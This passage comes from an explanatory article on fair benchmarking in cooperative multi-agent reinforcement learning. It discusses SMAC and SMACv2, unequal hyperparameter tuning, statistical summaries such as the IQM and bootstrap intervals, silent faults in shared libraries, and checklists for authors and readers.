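A 97% win rate on 3s5z is evidence that an algorithm can find a good sequence of actions, but not that its agents can respond to what they observe. A paper that tests mostly on maps like 3s5z measures a different ability from one that tests on 5m_vs_6m and corridor. Three of the four maps where the blind agents failed are also the ones where Hu and colleagues raised QMIX's win rate by at least 90 percentage points through tuning. So the maps that best test the agents' use of observations are also among the most sensitive to implementation details.

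Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 to prevent memorisation. It differs from SMAC in three ways:

- **Units.** The program draws each team at random before every battle. A Protoss unit, for example, is a Stalker or a Zealot with a probability of 45% each, and a powerful Colossus with a probability of 10%.
- **Starting positions.** The two teams start either as mirror images of each other or with the allies in the middle and enemies on all four diagonals.
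- **Ranges.** Each type of unit has its own sight and attack range, taken from StarCraft II, with a minimum attack range of 2. In SMAC, all units have the same ranges.

The 15 scenarios, five for each race, have between 5 and 20 allied units, and in some the enemy has extra units. The blind agents could not learn a good policy on any of them.

Scores on SMACv2 also need to be judged by a different standard. *AIR* points out that 100% is out of reach because some battles are very uneven. That is clearly true when the enemy has extra units. When the numbers are equal, both teams get the same unit types, so an unavoidable loss is more likely to come from an unfavourable starting position.

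SMACv2 already has its own variants. *AIR* describes the agents' field of view as a sector instead of a circle, but WhiRL's example program turns the sector view off. WhiRL also warns that results are comparable with its published baselines only on the correct version of StarCraft II. It recommends the installation script from the MAPPO code, whose notes specify version 4.10, whereas *AIR* uses 4.6.2.

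### MAPPO and QMIX on SMACv2

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO for 10 million steps with three seeds, using the QMIX code of Hu and colleagues. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO. It was far ahead on two Protoss scenarios. On most others, it learned faster but reached similar final performance. MAPPO was still improving in several scenarios when training ended, so a longer run might have changed the order. IPPO performed almost exactly like MAPPO.

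Two 2026 papers rank MAPPO and QMIX differently on the SMACv2 scenario with five Protoss units per side. In *MAGIC*, MAPPO won 47.5% of battles and QMIX 36.8%, with five seeds. In *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, QMIX won 26.0% and MAPPO 17.7%, with three seeds and about 3 million training steps. The second paper presents its SMACv2 results as a progress snapshot because its own method had trained for far fewer steps than the baselines.

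The short training could explain why both win rates are lower in the second paper. It could also explain QMIX's lead, since QMIX learned faster in the experiments of Ellis and colleagues. But training length alone is unlikely to account for the reversal. In *MAGIC*, MAPPO also had the larger area under the learning curve, 22.3 to QMIX's 15.4, so it didn't lead just by catching up at the end. Chance may have contributed, with only three and five seeds, and so may differences in code and settings.

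## How much does unequal tuning distort a comparison?

Even when two algorithms share a codebase, game version and scoring rule, researchers still have to choose hyperparameters for each, and they may tune one more than the other. Suppose a team tries 30 configurations of its new algorithm on a map and reports the best one, which wins 70% of battles. The team runs existing code for the baseline once with the default settings, and the baseline wins 50%. A 20-point gap like this can appear even if neither algorithm is better.

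### What a search is worth by itself

Imagine that win rates vary across configurations in the same way for both algorithms, following a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One configuration chosen at random then averages 50. The best of $n$ random configurations averages

$$50 + 10\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 30 draws, $m_n$ is about 2.04, so the best configuration averages about 70. Other tuning budgets give:

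| Configurations tried | Average win rate of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 5 | 61.6 |
| 10 | 65.4 |
| 30 | 70.4 |
| 100 | 75.1 |

The first few configurations bring most of the gain. Going from one to five adds almost 12 points, while going from 30 to 100 adds less than 5.

The calculation assumes that the configurations are independent, that the researcher measures each win rate without noise, and that the baseline's default is no better than a random choice. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because someone usually chose the defaults after they worked on some task. On a similar task, the gap would be smaller. On an unfamiliar task, the defaults may be no better than random, or worse. The normal distribution is also a simplification, since win rates can't go above 100% and many configurations never win on a hard map.

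If the two algorithms are equally good, the scores of the new one's 30 configurations and the baseline's single configuration are 31 draws from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so the new algorithm's best configuration beats the baseline with probability 30/31, or about 97%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

### Hyperparameter sensitivity

How much tuning matters in practice depends on the algorithm. With a single hyperparameter, a researcher can plot the score against its value. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the hyperparameter is easy to set if this curve is fairly flat over a wide range, and hard to set if the score changes a lot within a narrow range.

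Plots become impractical with many hyperparameters and several tasks. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a single number instead. They first put all tasks on a common scale, on which 0 is the 5th percentile of the results observed on a task and 1 is the 95th. If $\Gamma(e,h)$ is an algorithm's score on task $e$ with setting $h$, and there are $E$ tasks, its hyperparameter sensitivity is

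$$\Phi = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h)$$

The first term is the average score when the researcher tunes separately for each task. The second is the average score of the best single setting for all tasks. Here is an invented example with two tasks and three settings:

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
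| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

Tuning separately for each task gives an average score of 1.0, and the best single setting, B, gives 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.25. A researcher who tunes only on task 1 will pick A, which scores 0.2 on task 2. Readers who see only that result may conclude that the algorithm can't solve task 2, although setting C solves it well.

Adkins and colleagues found that one hyperparameter setting for single-agent PPO was near the top on the running robot HalfCheetah but did poorly on another robot, Swimmer, while a different setting was in the top quarter on both. Tasks can differ in the size of their rewards and in how much exploration they need, so there is little reason to expect the same learning rate or exploration bonus to suit them all.

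The main experiment tested PPO and six variants that rescale observations, value targets or advantages. It covered 625 settings of each algorithm (five values for each of four hyperparameters), with 200 runs per setting on each of five robots. No variant both raised the score after tuning and lowered sensitivity to hyperparameters. The three that rescale advantages raised both the score and the sensitivity.

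Two of those three versions divide advantages by the spread between high and low returns. Their sensitivity rose by more than their tuned score, so by definition the score of their best single setting fell. They therefore beat plain PPO if the researcher tunes for each robot but lose to it if one setting has to serve all five, so a paper could truthfully report either ranking.

Adkins and colleagues also counted how many hyperparameters a researcher must tune per task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some versions, performance levelled off after three were tuned, while for others it kept rising with each additional one. Two algorithms with the same sensitivity can therefore need very different amounts of tuning.

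The numbers depend on the tasks and the range of settings tested. Adding easy tasks on which every setting does well can make an algorithm look less sensitive, although the common scale partly counteracts this. The experiment covers only single-agent PPO, so it doesn't measure the sensitivity of MAPPO or QMIX.

### One setting for all maps or one per map

Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX on SMAC both separately for each map and with one general setting, which they chose on 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. They gave the other algorithms only a general setting. Comparing QMIX's two sets of results gives a rough estimate of the distortion from unequal tuning. Over the nine Hard and Super-Hard maps in both sets, its average win rate was 94.3% with the general setting and 97.3% with per-map tuning.

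The difference of three points looks small because it comes entirely from two of the nine maps, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z. The general setting also included a longer exploration period for 6h_vs_8z than for the other maps, so a strictly uniform setting might have done worse there.

On these two maps, the choice of tuning method could change the comparison with other algorithms. The median win rates, in per cent, were:

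| Map | QMIX, tuned per map | QMIX, general | QPLEX, general | VDN, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 93 | 75 | 68 | 43 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 93 | 84 | 78 | 87 |

Hu and colleagues compared the general settings with each other, which is fairer. If they had used the per-map scores for QMIX, its lead over QPLEX on 3s5z_vs_3s6z would have grown from 7 points to 25. On 6h_vs_8z, VDN would have trailed QMIX by 6 points instead of leading by 3.

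In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis and colleagues tuned on only one task per environment. They tried about the same number of hyperparameter combinations for every algorithm, with three seeds each, but searched less on SMAC to save computing time. For example, they fixed the learning rate at 0.0005 there but tried three values in most of the other environments. The fixed learning rate probably doesn't explain their IPPO's weaker results on SMAC, because Yu and colleagues settled on the same rate for the SMAC maps whose settings they list.

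### Equal budgets, different searches

Giving every algorithm the same number of trials isn't enough to make tuning equal if the search covers the important settings of one algorithm and not those of another.

The grid searches of Yu and colleagues for MAPPO and QMIX, which they describe as equivalent in size, covered these ranges on SMAC:

| MAPPO | Values | QMIX | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 4 | Learning rate | 4 |
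| Epochs | 3 | Rate of gradual target-network updates | 3 |
| Minibatches | 3 | Interval between full target-network updates | 3 |
| Clipping strength | 6 | Activation function | 2 |
| Activation function | 2 | Scale of the last layer's initial weights | 2 |
| Scale of the last layer's initial weights | 2 | | |
| Network type | 2 | | |

The MAPPO grid has 1,728 combinations, and the QMIX grid has at most 144. The team may have tried only some of them, so both algorithms could have had the same number of trials.

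The choice of which settings to tune is a bigger problem than the size of the grids. MAPPO's grid includes epochs, minibatches and clipping strength, which are among the settings that most affect MAPPO. QMIX's grid leaves out the length of exploration, the batch size and the size of the replay buffer. MAPPO's final settings varied between maps in epochs, clipping strength and network type, while QMIX's varied only in the scale of the initial weights. A larger search over the same QMIX ranges would probably not have improved its results much.

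Yu and colleagues also checked that each baseline matched or exceeded the results in its original paper. This catches a broken implementation, but a poorly tuned baseline can still pass if the original results were poor. QMIX won no battles on 6h_vs_8z in the first SMAC experiments, so a win rate of 9.4% passes the check, even though better settings raise it above 80%.

Using similar settings for every algorithm can also be unfair. To make network sizes more comparable, Hu and colleagues shrank the critic of LICA, an algorithm without QMIX's monotonicity condition, to about 1/76 of its original size. They also trained LICA on 10 million samples, while its own paper used 64 million. LICA's median win rate was 0% on three of the nine hardest maps and below 10% on three others. Its design may have caused these low win rates, but the smaller critic and shorter training may also have contributed.

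#### How many trials does an extra hyperparameter deserve?

New algorithms often have more hyperparameters than the ones they extend, and researchers disagree about what equal tuning means in that case. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave every method 50 trials. The baselines, independent Q-learning and IPPO, tuned only the learning rate, while the new versions tuned three hyperparameters. Fifty trials can test 50 learning rates, but across three hyperparameters they are equivalent to a grid with fewer than four values for each. This seems to favour the baselines, but many of their trials may have gone into refining a learning rate that was already good, while their other settings stayed fixed.

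*Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead scales the number of trials with the number of parameters. A method called MARS got 80 trials and plain MAPPO got 40, because MARS has one more parameter. If that parameter had no effect and the trials were random, the best of 80 would still beat the best of 40 two times out of three. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 10, the average advantage would be 2.7 points. The paper also gave 80 trials to a version of MAPPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits. That version is the better control for MARS because it also has the extra parameter and the same number of trials.

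Even a carefully matched tuning search can leave out an important setting. For TANDEM, Saleh Abadi and colleagues tuned their method and all the baselines with the same software, protocol and budget, and kept the tuning seeds separate from the test seeds. But the Q-learning baselines all used a default schedule that reduces the share of random actions over 2,000 episodes, and training lasted only 1,000. They were still choosing 52.5% of their actions at random when training ended. They took no random actions in the tests, so this didn't lower their scores directly, but it may have limited how well they learned to coordinate.

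### When published settings fall short

A researcher without the resources to search for good settings may copy them from a paper or a code library. Walton and Lisy (2021) tested how well this works in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*. OpenSpiel is a library of games and learning algorithms, and its default settings are mostly meant for Kuhn poker, a very small card game. Many of the original papers report results on larger games, such as Leduc poker. These are competitive two-player games, but the problem of reproducing a baseline is the same. Walton and Lisy measured exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply to the opponent's strategy, so lower is better.

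Algorithms sometimes performed worse with copied settings than they did after tuning. For regression CFR, the settings from OpenSpiel's paper and example code roughly reproduced OpenSpiel's published result, which was worse than the original paper's. Trying three learning rates was enough to beat the original result. For neural replicator dynamics, the default settings did poorly on Leduc poker, and a wider search improved the result substantially and brought it close to the original.

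Walton and Lisy matched or exceeded the best reported performance in most cases. However, the neural-network version of exploitability descent worked on Kuhn poker but not on the larger games, where it sometimes failed to improve even after the same tuning. Policy-gradient methods reached comparable final exploitability, but their learning curves differed, and one variant that had done relatively poorly in its original paper ranked higher in the reproduction.

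Searching over settings can help identify why results differ. If a new learning rate closes the gap, as it did with regression CFR, the settings were probably the cause, but if a broad search doesn't close it, the code is more likely to be responsible. Walton and Lisy suspected that OpenSpiel's exploitability descent needed several gradient steps before each new best response, which would have required changing the program.

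### Staged searches in MARL-BattleGrounds

Researchers can use less compute by testing many settings in short runs and continuing only the best. Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026), in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, did this for six baselines in a new game in which two teams of five fight each other. The baselines were two versions each of IPPO and MAPPO, plus QMIX and a second Q-learning method, PQN-VDN.

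The search had two stages, with 40 million game steps per run and the same three seeds for each configuration:

1. In the first 54 runs, the team varied the learning rate and the amount of experience per update for QMIX, the batch size and amount of experience for PQN-VDN, and only the learning rate for the PPO methods.
2. In the next 30 runs, it changed one setting at a time for the two Q-learning methods.

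To pass, a change had to raise the average score margin by more than 2 points and win on at least two of the three seeds. The second condition is weak by itself, because a change with no effect would meet it half the time. No change to the PPO methods passed. For both Q-learning methods, multiplying the rewards by 10 passed and gave the largest gain.

The team then continued one run per method to about 250 million steps. For most methods, it picked the best single run rather than the configuration with the best average. The QMIX run it picked apparently didn't use the tenfold rewards, although that change had passed the test.

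After 40 million steps, every baseline lost to the game's scripted opponents. QMIX came closest, trailing by 1.7 points per game. After longer training, all six baselines ranked above the scripts, and the version of IPPO with memory ranked first. The best method therefore depended on the length of training, and the best hyperparameter settings may too.

The Q-learning methods also got more tuning trials, while Hawili and colleagues had designed the training reward using MAPPO, so the reward may have suited the PPO methods better. It's hard to tell which had the larger effect on the ranking.

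### Is equal tuning worth the cost?

One objection to these demands is that thorough tuning takes more computing time than most researchers have. The QMIX grid of Hu and colleagues has 576 combinations, and at nine hours per run, running each combination with one seed on one map would take a desktop computer 216 days. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) tuned five algorithms on three sets of tasks, with 75 trials per algorithm on each set and four seeds per trial, which took 4,500 training runs. The sensitivity study of Adkins and colleagues used about 4.5 years of GPU time.

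A fair comparison doesn't require a search on this scale, though. Two equally good algorithms have the same expected score after five trials each, just as they do after 100 each. Shorter tuning runs reduce the computation further. *Certifying cooperation* used tuning runs of 150,000 or 400,000 steps instead of the million in its final experiments, after checking that performance had largely stabilised by then. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, the two search stages took 77.6 hours of processor time in total.

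Small budgets do favour algorithms that are easy to tune. Suppose algorithm A's win rates have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5 across configurations, while algorithm B's have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10:

| Configurations tried for each | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| 30 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| 100 | 72.5 | 75.1 |

A is the better choice for someone who can run only five trials, and B for someone who can run 100. A paper that reports only one of these comparisons should at least state how many trials it used.

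Many people will use an algorithm without tuning it, so its performance at default settings is useful to know. That is a good reason to compare defaults with defaults, but it doesn't justify comparing a tuned algorithm with an untuned one. Even a comparison of defaults can favor the new algorithm, because its inventors have often chosen its defaults on the same maps that appear in the results table. A fairer test would fix both sets of defaults in advance and use maps on which nobody has tuned either algorithm.

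## What does a fair comparison require?

Two algorithms that share a codebase, task, scoring rule and tuning budget can still get different scores by chance. The seed changes the networks' initial weights and the agents' exploration, so a second set of runs with new seeds would give a different average. A fair comparison needs enough runs to separate this noise from a real difference, and a summary of the scores that doesn't favour either algorithm.

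### How many runs are enough?

If $n$ runs have an average score $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a constant from Student's t distribution, 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the algorithm's true average. With a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds, the intervals have these widths:

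| Runs per algorithm | One algorithm's average | Difference between two algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±19 | ±22 |
| 10 | ±11 | ±14 |
| 20 | ±7 | ±10 |

With five runs per algorithm, one has to lead by about 22 points before the interval for the difference excludes zero. In *MAGIC*, MAPPO led QMIX by 10.7 points on the SMACv2 Protoss scenario with five seeds, which would not be enough at this noise level.

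In the SMAC experiments of Yu and colleagues, MAPPO's standard deviation was 2.8 points on MMM2 and 34.0 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, so 15 is not extreme, and the number of runs a comparison needs depends on the map. The formula also assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, which is wrong when some runs win nearly every battle and others win none.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for single-agent safe reinforcement learning, measured how the interval shrinks in practice by training every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The interval's half-width fell from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and further seeds helped little. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs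 happened to agree. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is reliable.

Testing each trained team in more battles takes less compute than training more teams, but it removes only a small part of the noise. If a team wins 80% of its battles in the long run, a test of 32 battles has a standard error of about 7 points. Combined with a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds, this gives a total standard deviation of 16.6. With 320 battles the total falls to 15.2, and the confidence interval for five runs narrows only from ±20.6 to ±18.8.

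### Summarising many maps

Most papers test on several maps, and combining the results gives more data. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how to combine results when there are few runs. They trained five single-agent algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of those runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. The usual summary, the median score over games, needed 50 to 100 runs per game before its uncertainty became small, which is more than most research groups can do.

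Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) instead. It pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. In this invented example, two algorithms have four runs on each of two maps, and the scores are win rates in per cent:

| Algorithm | Map 1 | Map 2 | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 92, 94, 96 | 0, 52, 60, 64 | 68.5 | 76.5 |
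| B | 80, 84, 86, 91 | 50, 54, 58, 62 | 70.6 | 71.0 |

For A, the middle four scores are 60, 64, 90 and 92, which average 76.5. A has the higher IQM but B has the higher mean, because one of A's runs failed. The IQM is the better guide if that failure was a fluke, but someone who can train only once may prefer B if A generally fails in one run out of eight.

Agarwal and colleagues measure the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. The computer redraws four runs for each map from that map's original four, with replacement, and calculates the IQM of all the redrawn runs. For A, one redraw might contain 90, 92, 92 and 96 on map 1 and 0, 0, 0 and 52 on map 2, with an IQM of 58.5. The middle 95% of the IQMs from many redraws form the interval. "Stratified" means that every redraw keeps the same number of runs per map, so none scores high just by including more runs from the easy map.

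In the example, the interval is 60.5 to 78.5 for A and 67 to 74 for B. In about 5% of redraws, A's failed run appears at least three times, and A then always scores below B. The 95% interval for the difference therefore includes zero, and A's lead of 5.5 points is not reliable. These intervals are probably too narrow. When Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm, intervals from three runs per game contained the true value too rarely, but intervals from ten runs were good.

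Another of their measures, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other on the same task, averaged over tasks. On map 1, A wins 15 of the 16 pairings, and on map 2 it wins 8, so the probability is about 0.72. This measure ignores the size of each win. A performance profile adds that information by plotting the share of runs above each score. All of B's runs score above 40, compared with seven of A's eight, but three of A's runs score above 91 and none of B's do.

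Applying these tools to published results weakened many claims. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, Agarwal and colleagues found that several algorithms had only a 50% to 70% probability of beating the algorithm they were said to improve on. They advise against replacing the intervals with a significance test, because a non-significant result doesn't show that two algorithms are equal, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant.

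The IQM can also hide progress on the hardest map. Suppose an algorithm is run equally often on four maps and always scores 95, 90, 85 and 0 on them, for an IQM of 87.5. If a new version raises only the fourth map's score, from 0 to 60, the IQM stays the same because the calculation discards all of that map's runs in both cases. Castro recommends that researchers rely less on aggregate scores and analyse individual games, and this example is a good reason to do the same with maps.

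### How often papers report uncertainty

In the survey by Gorsane and colleagues, 33.8% of papers on cooperative MARL reported no measure of uncertainty. Another 31.2% reported a standard deviation, 20.8% a 95% confidence interval and 13.0% an interquartile range. Singh and colleagues found that 31% of the 29 later papers they surveyed reported no measure of spread. The drop from 33.8% amounts to less than one of the 29 papers, so it isn't evidence of improvement.

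A fifth of the later papers also didn't specify whether their scores were means, medians or something else. The share of papers that reported the number of test episodes fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, although a fall of this size could be due to chance.

Papers that show error bars can still be hard to compare, because the bars may represent different quantities. For five runs with a standard deviation of 15, a plot can show a band of ±15 for the standard deviation, ±6.7 for the standard error or ±19 for the 95% confidence interval. A reader who mistakes the standard error for the confidence interval will think the result is almost three times as precise as it is.

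### A standard protocol for cooperative tasks

Gorsane and colleagues combined the tools of Agarwal and colleagues with their own survey results into a protocol that any paper on cooperative MARL could use by default:

1. Choose more than one environment, and use a fixed set of tasks, ideally one that the environment's designers have specified. Include at least the best published algorithm of the same type as the new one. Tune all baselines with the same compute budget.
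2. Train each algorithm ten times on each task, for 2 million steps per run.
3. Every 10,000 steps, play 32 test episodes. Record the average return with a 95% confidence interval, along with the environment's own measure, such as the win rate.
4. After training, take the best joint policy found along the way and test it in 320 new episodes.
5. Rescale the returns on each task to a range from 0 to 1.
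6. Arrange the results in a table with one row per run and one column per task. From it, calculate the IQM with a stratified bootstrap interval, the probability of improvement and the performance profiles.
7. Publish all hyperparameters, code-level details and computing requirements, the results for every task, ablations, the raw data and the code.

The rescaling in step 5 uses the lowest and highest returns of any algorithm in the comparison:

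$$\tilde{G} = \frac{G - G_{\min}}{G_{\max} - G_{\min}}$$

The protocol also includes the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target score. If the target is 1 and no score exceeds 1, the gap equals one minus the mean, so failed runs affect it as much as they affect the mean.

A fair comparison takes a lot of computing time. Running five algorithms ten times each on 14 SMAC maps takes 700 runs. Hu and colleagues' desktop computer needed nine hours for 10 million steps. At that speed, 700 runs of about 2 million steps each would take about 50 days, not counting tuning.

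### Where the protocol can mislead

#### Two million steps

Gorsane and colleagues chose 2 million steps as a default because it was the most common training length in their survey, though they acknowledge that early SMAC papers dominate this figure. They argue that longer training is often unjustified, but the example they plot is 2s3z, an easy map on which Ellis and colleagues' blind MAPPO did as well as the normal version. That example provides little support for using the same default on harder maps.

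A short training budget particularly disadvantages PPO methods. In 2 million environment steps, MAPPO collects 625 batches of 3,200 steps and takes 3,125 gradient steps, assuming five epochs per batch and no minibatches. QMIX can reuse old battles from its replay buffer, so if it updates after every 60-step battle, it takes about 33,000 gradient steps on the same amount of experience. Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO for up to 10 million steps, which closed most of its gap to RODE on MMM2.

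Gorsane and colleagues support interpreting results as a function of the compute budget. A paper can do this by reporting scores at two or three training lengths.

#### Normalised scores

Because $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$ come from the algorithms in the comparison, adding a weak baseline can change the ranking of the others. Suppose algorithm C has returns of 90 and 40 on two tasks, and D has 80 and 60. Their average normalised scores depend on which other algorithm the paper includes:

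| Third algorithm | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One with returns of 0 and 40 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| One with returns of 80 and 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The third algorithm stretches the scale on the task where it fails, so the difference between C and D there looks small. Fixed reference points avoid this problem. For example, 0 could be the return of a random policy and 1 the highest possible return, if it is known. SMAC win rates already have a fixed scale, so they need no normalisation.

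#### The best checkpoint

Step 4 retests the best policy because it was selected for the highest score among 200 tests in a run of 2 million steps, and that score is partly luck. The retest helps only if the paper reports the average over the 320 new episodes instead of the earlier score.

Comparing scores that use a maximum with scores that don't can reverse a conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues found that the algorithm CURL had appeared better than an older one, DER, because the CURL paper used a maximum during evaluation and the published DER scores did not. When they scored DER the same way, its results were far better than those reported for CURL.

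#### Equal compute

Equal compute can mean an equal number of trials or equal computing time, and the two can differ greatly. In the JaxMARL library, described below, a training run on its StarCraft-like task takes about 10 minutes with PPO and 60 with Q-learning. At those speeds, ten hours of computing would allow 60 trials for MAPPO, which uses PPO, and ten for QMIX, which uses Q-learning.

The protocol also covers only cooperative tasks, where a team's score doesn't depend on an opponent that is also learning. For other settings, *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* proposes having agents trained with different algorithms and seeds play each other, and bootstrapping the results.

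### What shared libraries solve and what they spread

Running every algorithm in one codebase removes many accidental differences, which was the purpose of EPyMARL. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* argues that having several agents multiplies the implementation details that affect returns, which makes the benefit of a new algorithm hard to measure without common code.

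Bettini, Prorok and Moens (2023), in *BenchMARL*, extended this idea from the algorithms to the whole experiment. Their library keeps every setting in configuration files, separate from the program, so that researchers can share the exact setup of a run. Automated tests run complete training iterations for all tasks and algorithms. Researchers can load the results directly into the analysis software that Gorsane and colleagues released. BenchMARL shares a results format with Mava, a library built on the numerical framework JAX, so researchers can analyse runs from both together.

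A study can use good statistical tools and still have too little data. Bettini and colleagues compared nine algorithms on three robot tasks and reported interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals, but they trained only three seeds per task, and Agarwal and colleagues had found such intervals too narrow with three seeds. Even in a common codebase, QMIX and the other Q-learning methods had to use a version of the tasks with discrete actions instead of continuous ones, which may explain part of their weaker results.

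Researchers who take baselines from different libraries reintroduce differences in implementation. In a pilot study, Hundal and colleagues found that one library's version of DQN filled in missing video frames with copies while another's used zeros, and that the two reduced exploration on different schedules.

A shared library also gives any flaw it contains to everyone who uses it. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, list faults that developers and users have found in widely used libraries. None of them caused an error message. They include:

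| Software | Fault |
|---|---|
| MAPPO's SMACv2 wrapper | Training treated filler steps after an agent's death as real experience |
| RLlib | An agent without a final observation received a reward of 0 instead of its real reward |
| RLlib 2.53 | The log contained one agent's return instead of the team's total |
| PettingZoo 1.22 | The program turned some continuous actions into whole numbers |
| Tianshou 0.4.2 | Rewards earned during the opponent's move disappeared |

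The list doesn't include how much each fault changed published scores. The MAPPO fault is particularly concerning because the treatment of dead agents strongly affected MAPPO's win rate on SMAC. If two papers both used the faulty wrapper, their results would agree, which would look like a successful replication.

Learning curves are a poor way to find such faults. Gou and Lu deliberately introduced up to 23 faults into the data passing between the environment and single-agent PPO on four simulated robot tasks, with three seeds each. Unless a fault affected every value, requiring a minimum improvement during training caught at most one faulty run in ten. Comparing the final return with those of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. Recording each step at both the environment and the training program, then comparing the two records, caught every fault in the exchanged data on the three tasks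 where they tried it. On one of those tasks, this added a median of 3% to the training time.

A silent fault doesn't necessarily make a baseline weak, since most of the faulty runs still produced good policies. Of the 728 that passed both checks on returns, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free runs in a clean test. But Gou and Lu used tasks with frequent rewards and an algorithm without a replay buffer, and they caution that the result may not hold elsewhere. A fault in rewards or logs can still make two equally good algorithms appear different if it affects only one of them.

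### What faster simulation allows

Running many seeds now takes much less time in some environments. In *JaxMARL*, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote common MARL environments and algorithms in JAX so that simulation and training run together on one GPU. Older pipelines simulate the game on the CPU and copy data to and from the GPU. JAX can also train many independent runs at once.

A single IPPO run on a particle-environment task was about 14 times as fast as with older libraries, and many simultaneous runs were up to 12,500 times as fast per run. For QMIX, 1,024 training runs took 198 seconds, while one run with PyMARL took 70 minutes. That many runs would let a researcher try 102 configurations with ten seeds each. On such tasks, computing time is no longer a good reason to use three seeds or an untuned baseline.

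The gains are smaller for SMAC and Q-learning, where many MARL researchers need them. SMAC depends on the StarCraft II program, so Rutherford and colleagues built SMAX, a similar game with different dynamics and a different scripted opponent, and win rates on the two aren't comparable. Q-learning benefits less than PPO. Its replay buffers take up so much memory that Rutherford and colleagues left Hanabi and the two largest SMAX maps out of their comparison of the two families.

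The speed also depends on running many copies of the environment in parallel. With one copy of the Spread task, the JAX version is about 15 times slower than the original. Running more copies can mean larger batches for MAPPO or fewer network updates for QMIX. Both changes affect performance, so settings tuned on an older library may not suit the faster one.

Rutherford and colleagues checked parts of their library using a method other developers could copy. For Hanabi, they replayed 10,000 recorded sequences of actions and confirmed that their version produced the same states and returns as the original. This is much stronger evidence that the two versions match than similar learning curves would be.

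### Do recent papers follow the protocol?

The two surveys end in 2022, and practice in individual papers since then is mixed. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (November 2026) takes its environments from JaxMARL and BenchMARL and normalises returns separately for each task. It trains for 30 million steps on SMAX and the particle environments, 15 times the protocol's default. But it uses five seeds and shows standard deviations. *MAGIC* also uses five seeds, with standard deviations or shaded bands, and describes its statistical tests in an appendix. *MARPO* averages the win rate over the last 2 million training steps instead of retesting the best policy.

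These three papers are too few to estimate how common each practice is, but they suggest that using five seeds is still normal even where faster software is available. Formanek and colleagues also found that five was the most common number of seeds in the five papers on learning from recorded data that they examined.

Departing from the protocol is sometimes reasonable. Training PPO for 30 million steps may be a better choice than 2 million, and averaging many tests from late in training makes the result depend less on luck than using a single test. Using only five seeds is harder to justify on a task that takes minutes to train.

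### A checklist for authors

- Choose the maps, training lengths, scoring rule and number of runs before the main experiments.
- Name the code library and its version, the game version, the observation and reward options, and the value network's input.
- Check each baseline against its original paper, as Henderson and colleagues recommend, and against the best later result on the same task.
- Tune the settings that matter for each algorithm, and report the number of trials and the computing time that each received.
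- Use new seeds for the final runs, and at least ten of them. Add more on maps where some runs fail.
- Test the old algorithm with the new one's implementation details, and the new one without them.
- Report the final policy and, if users can save copies, the best policy after a retest in new episodes.
- Give the score on every map and an interval for the difference between algorithms, and label the error bars.
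- Publish the score of every run, the configuration files and the code.

### A shorter checklist for readers

- Look up the baseline's best published score on the same map, with the same game version and a similar training length. A MAPPO that rarely wins on corridor is probably a weak one.
- Check whether the baseline received as much tuning as the new algorithm, on settings that matter for it.
- Compare the lead with the noise. With five runs and a standard deviation of 15, a lead below about 22 points could easily be chance.
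- Give little weight to maps where the baseline already wins nearly every battle.

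## Do newer algorithms still win against well-implemented baselines?

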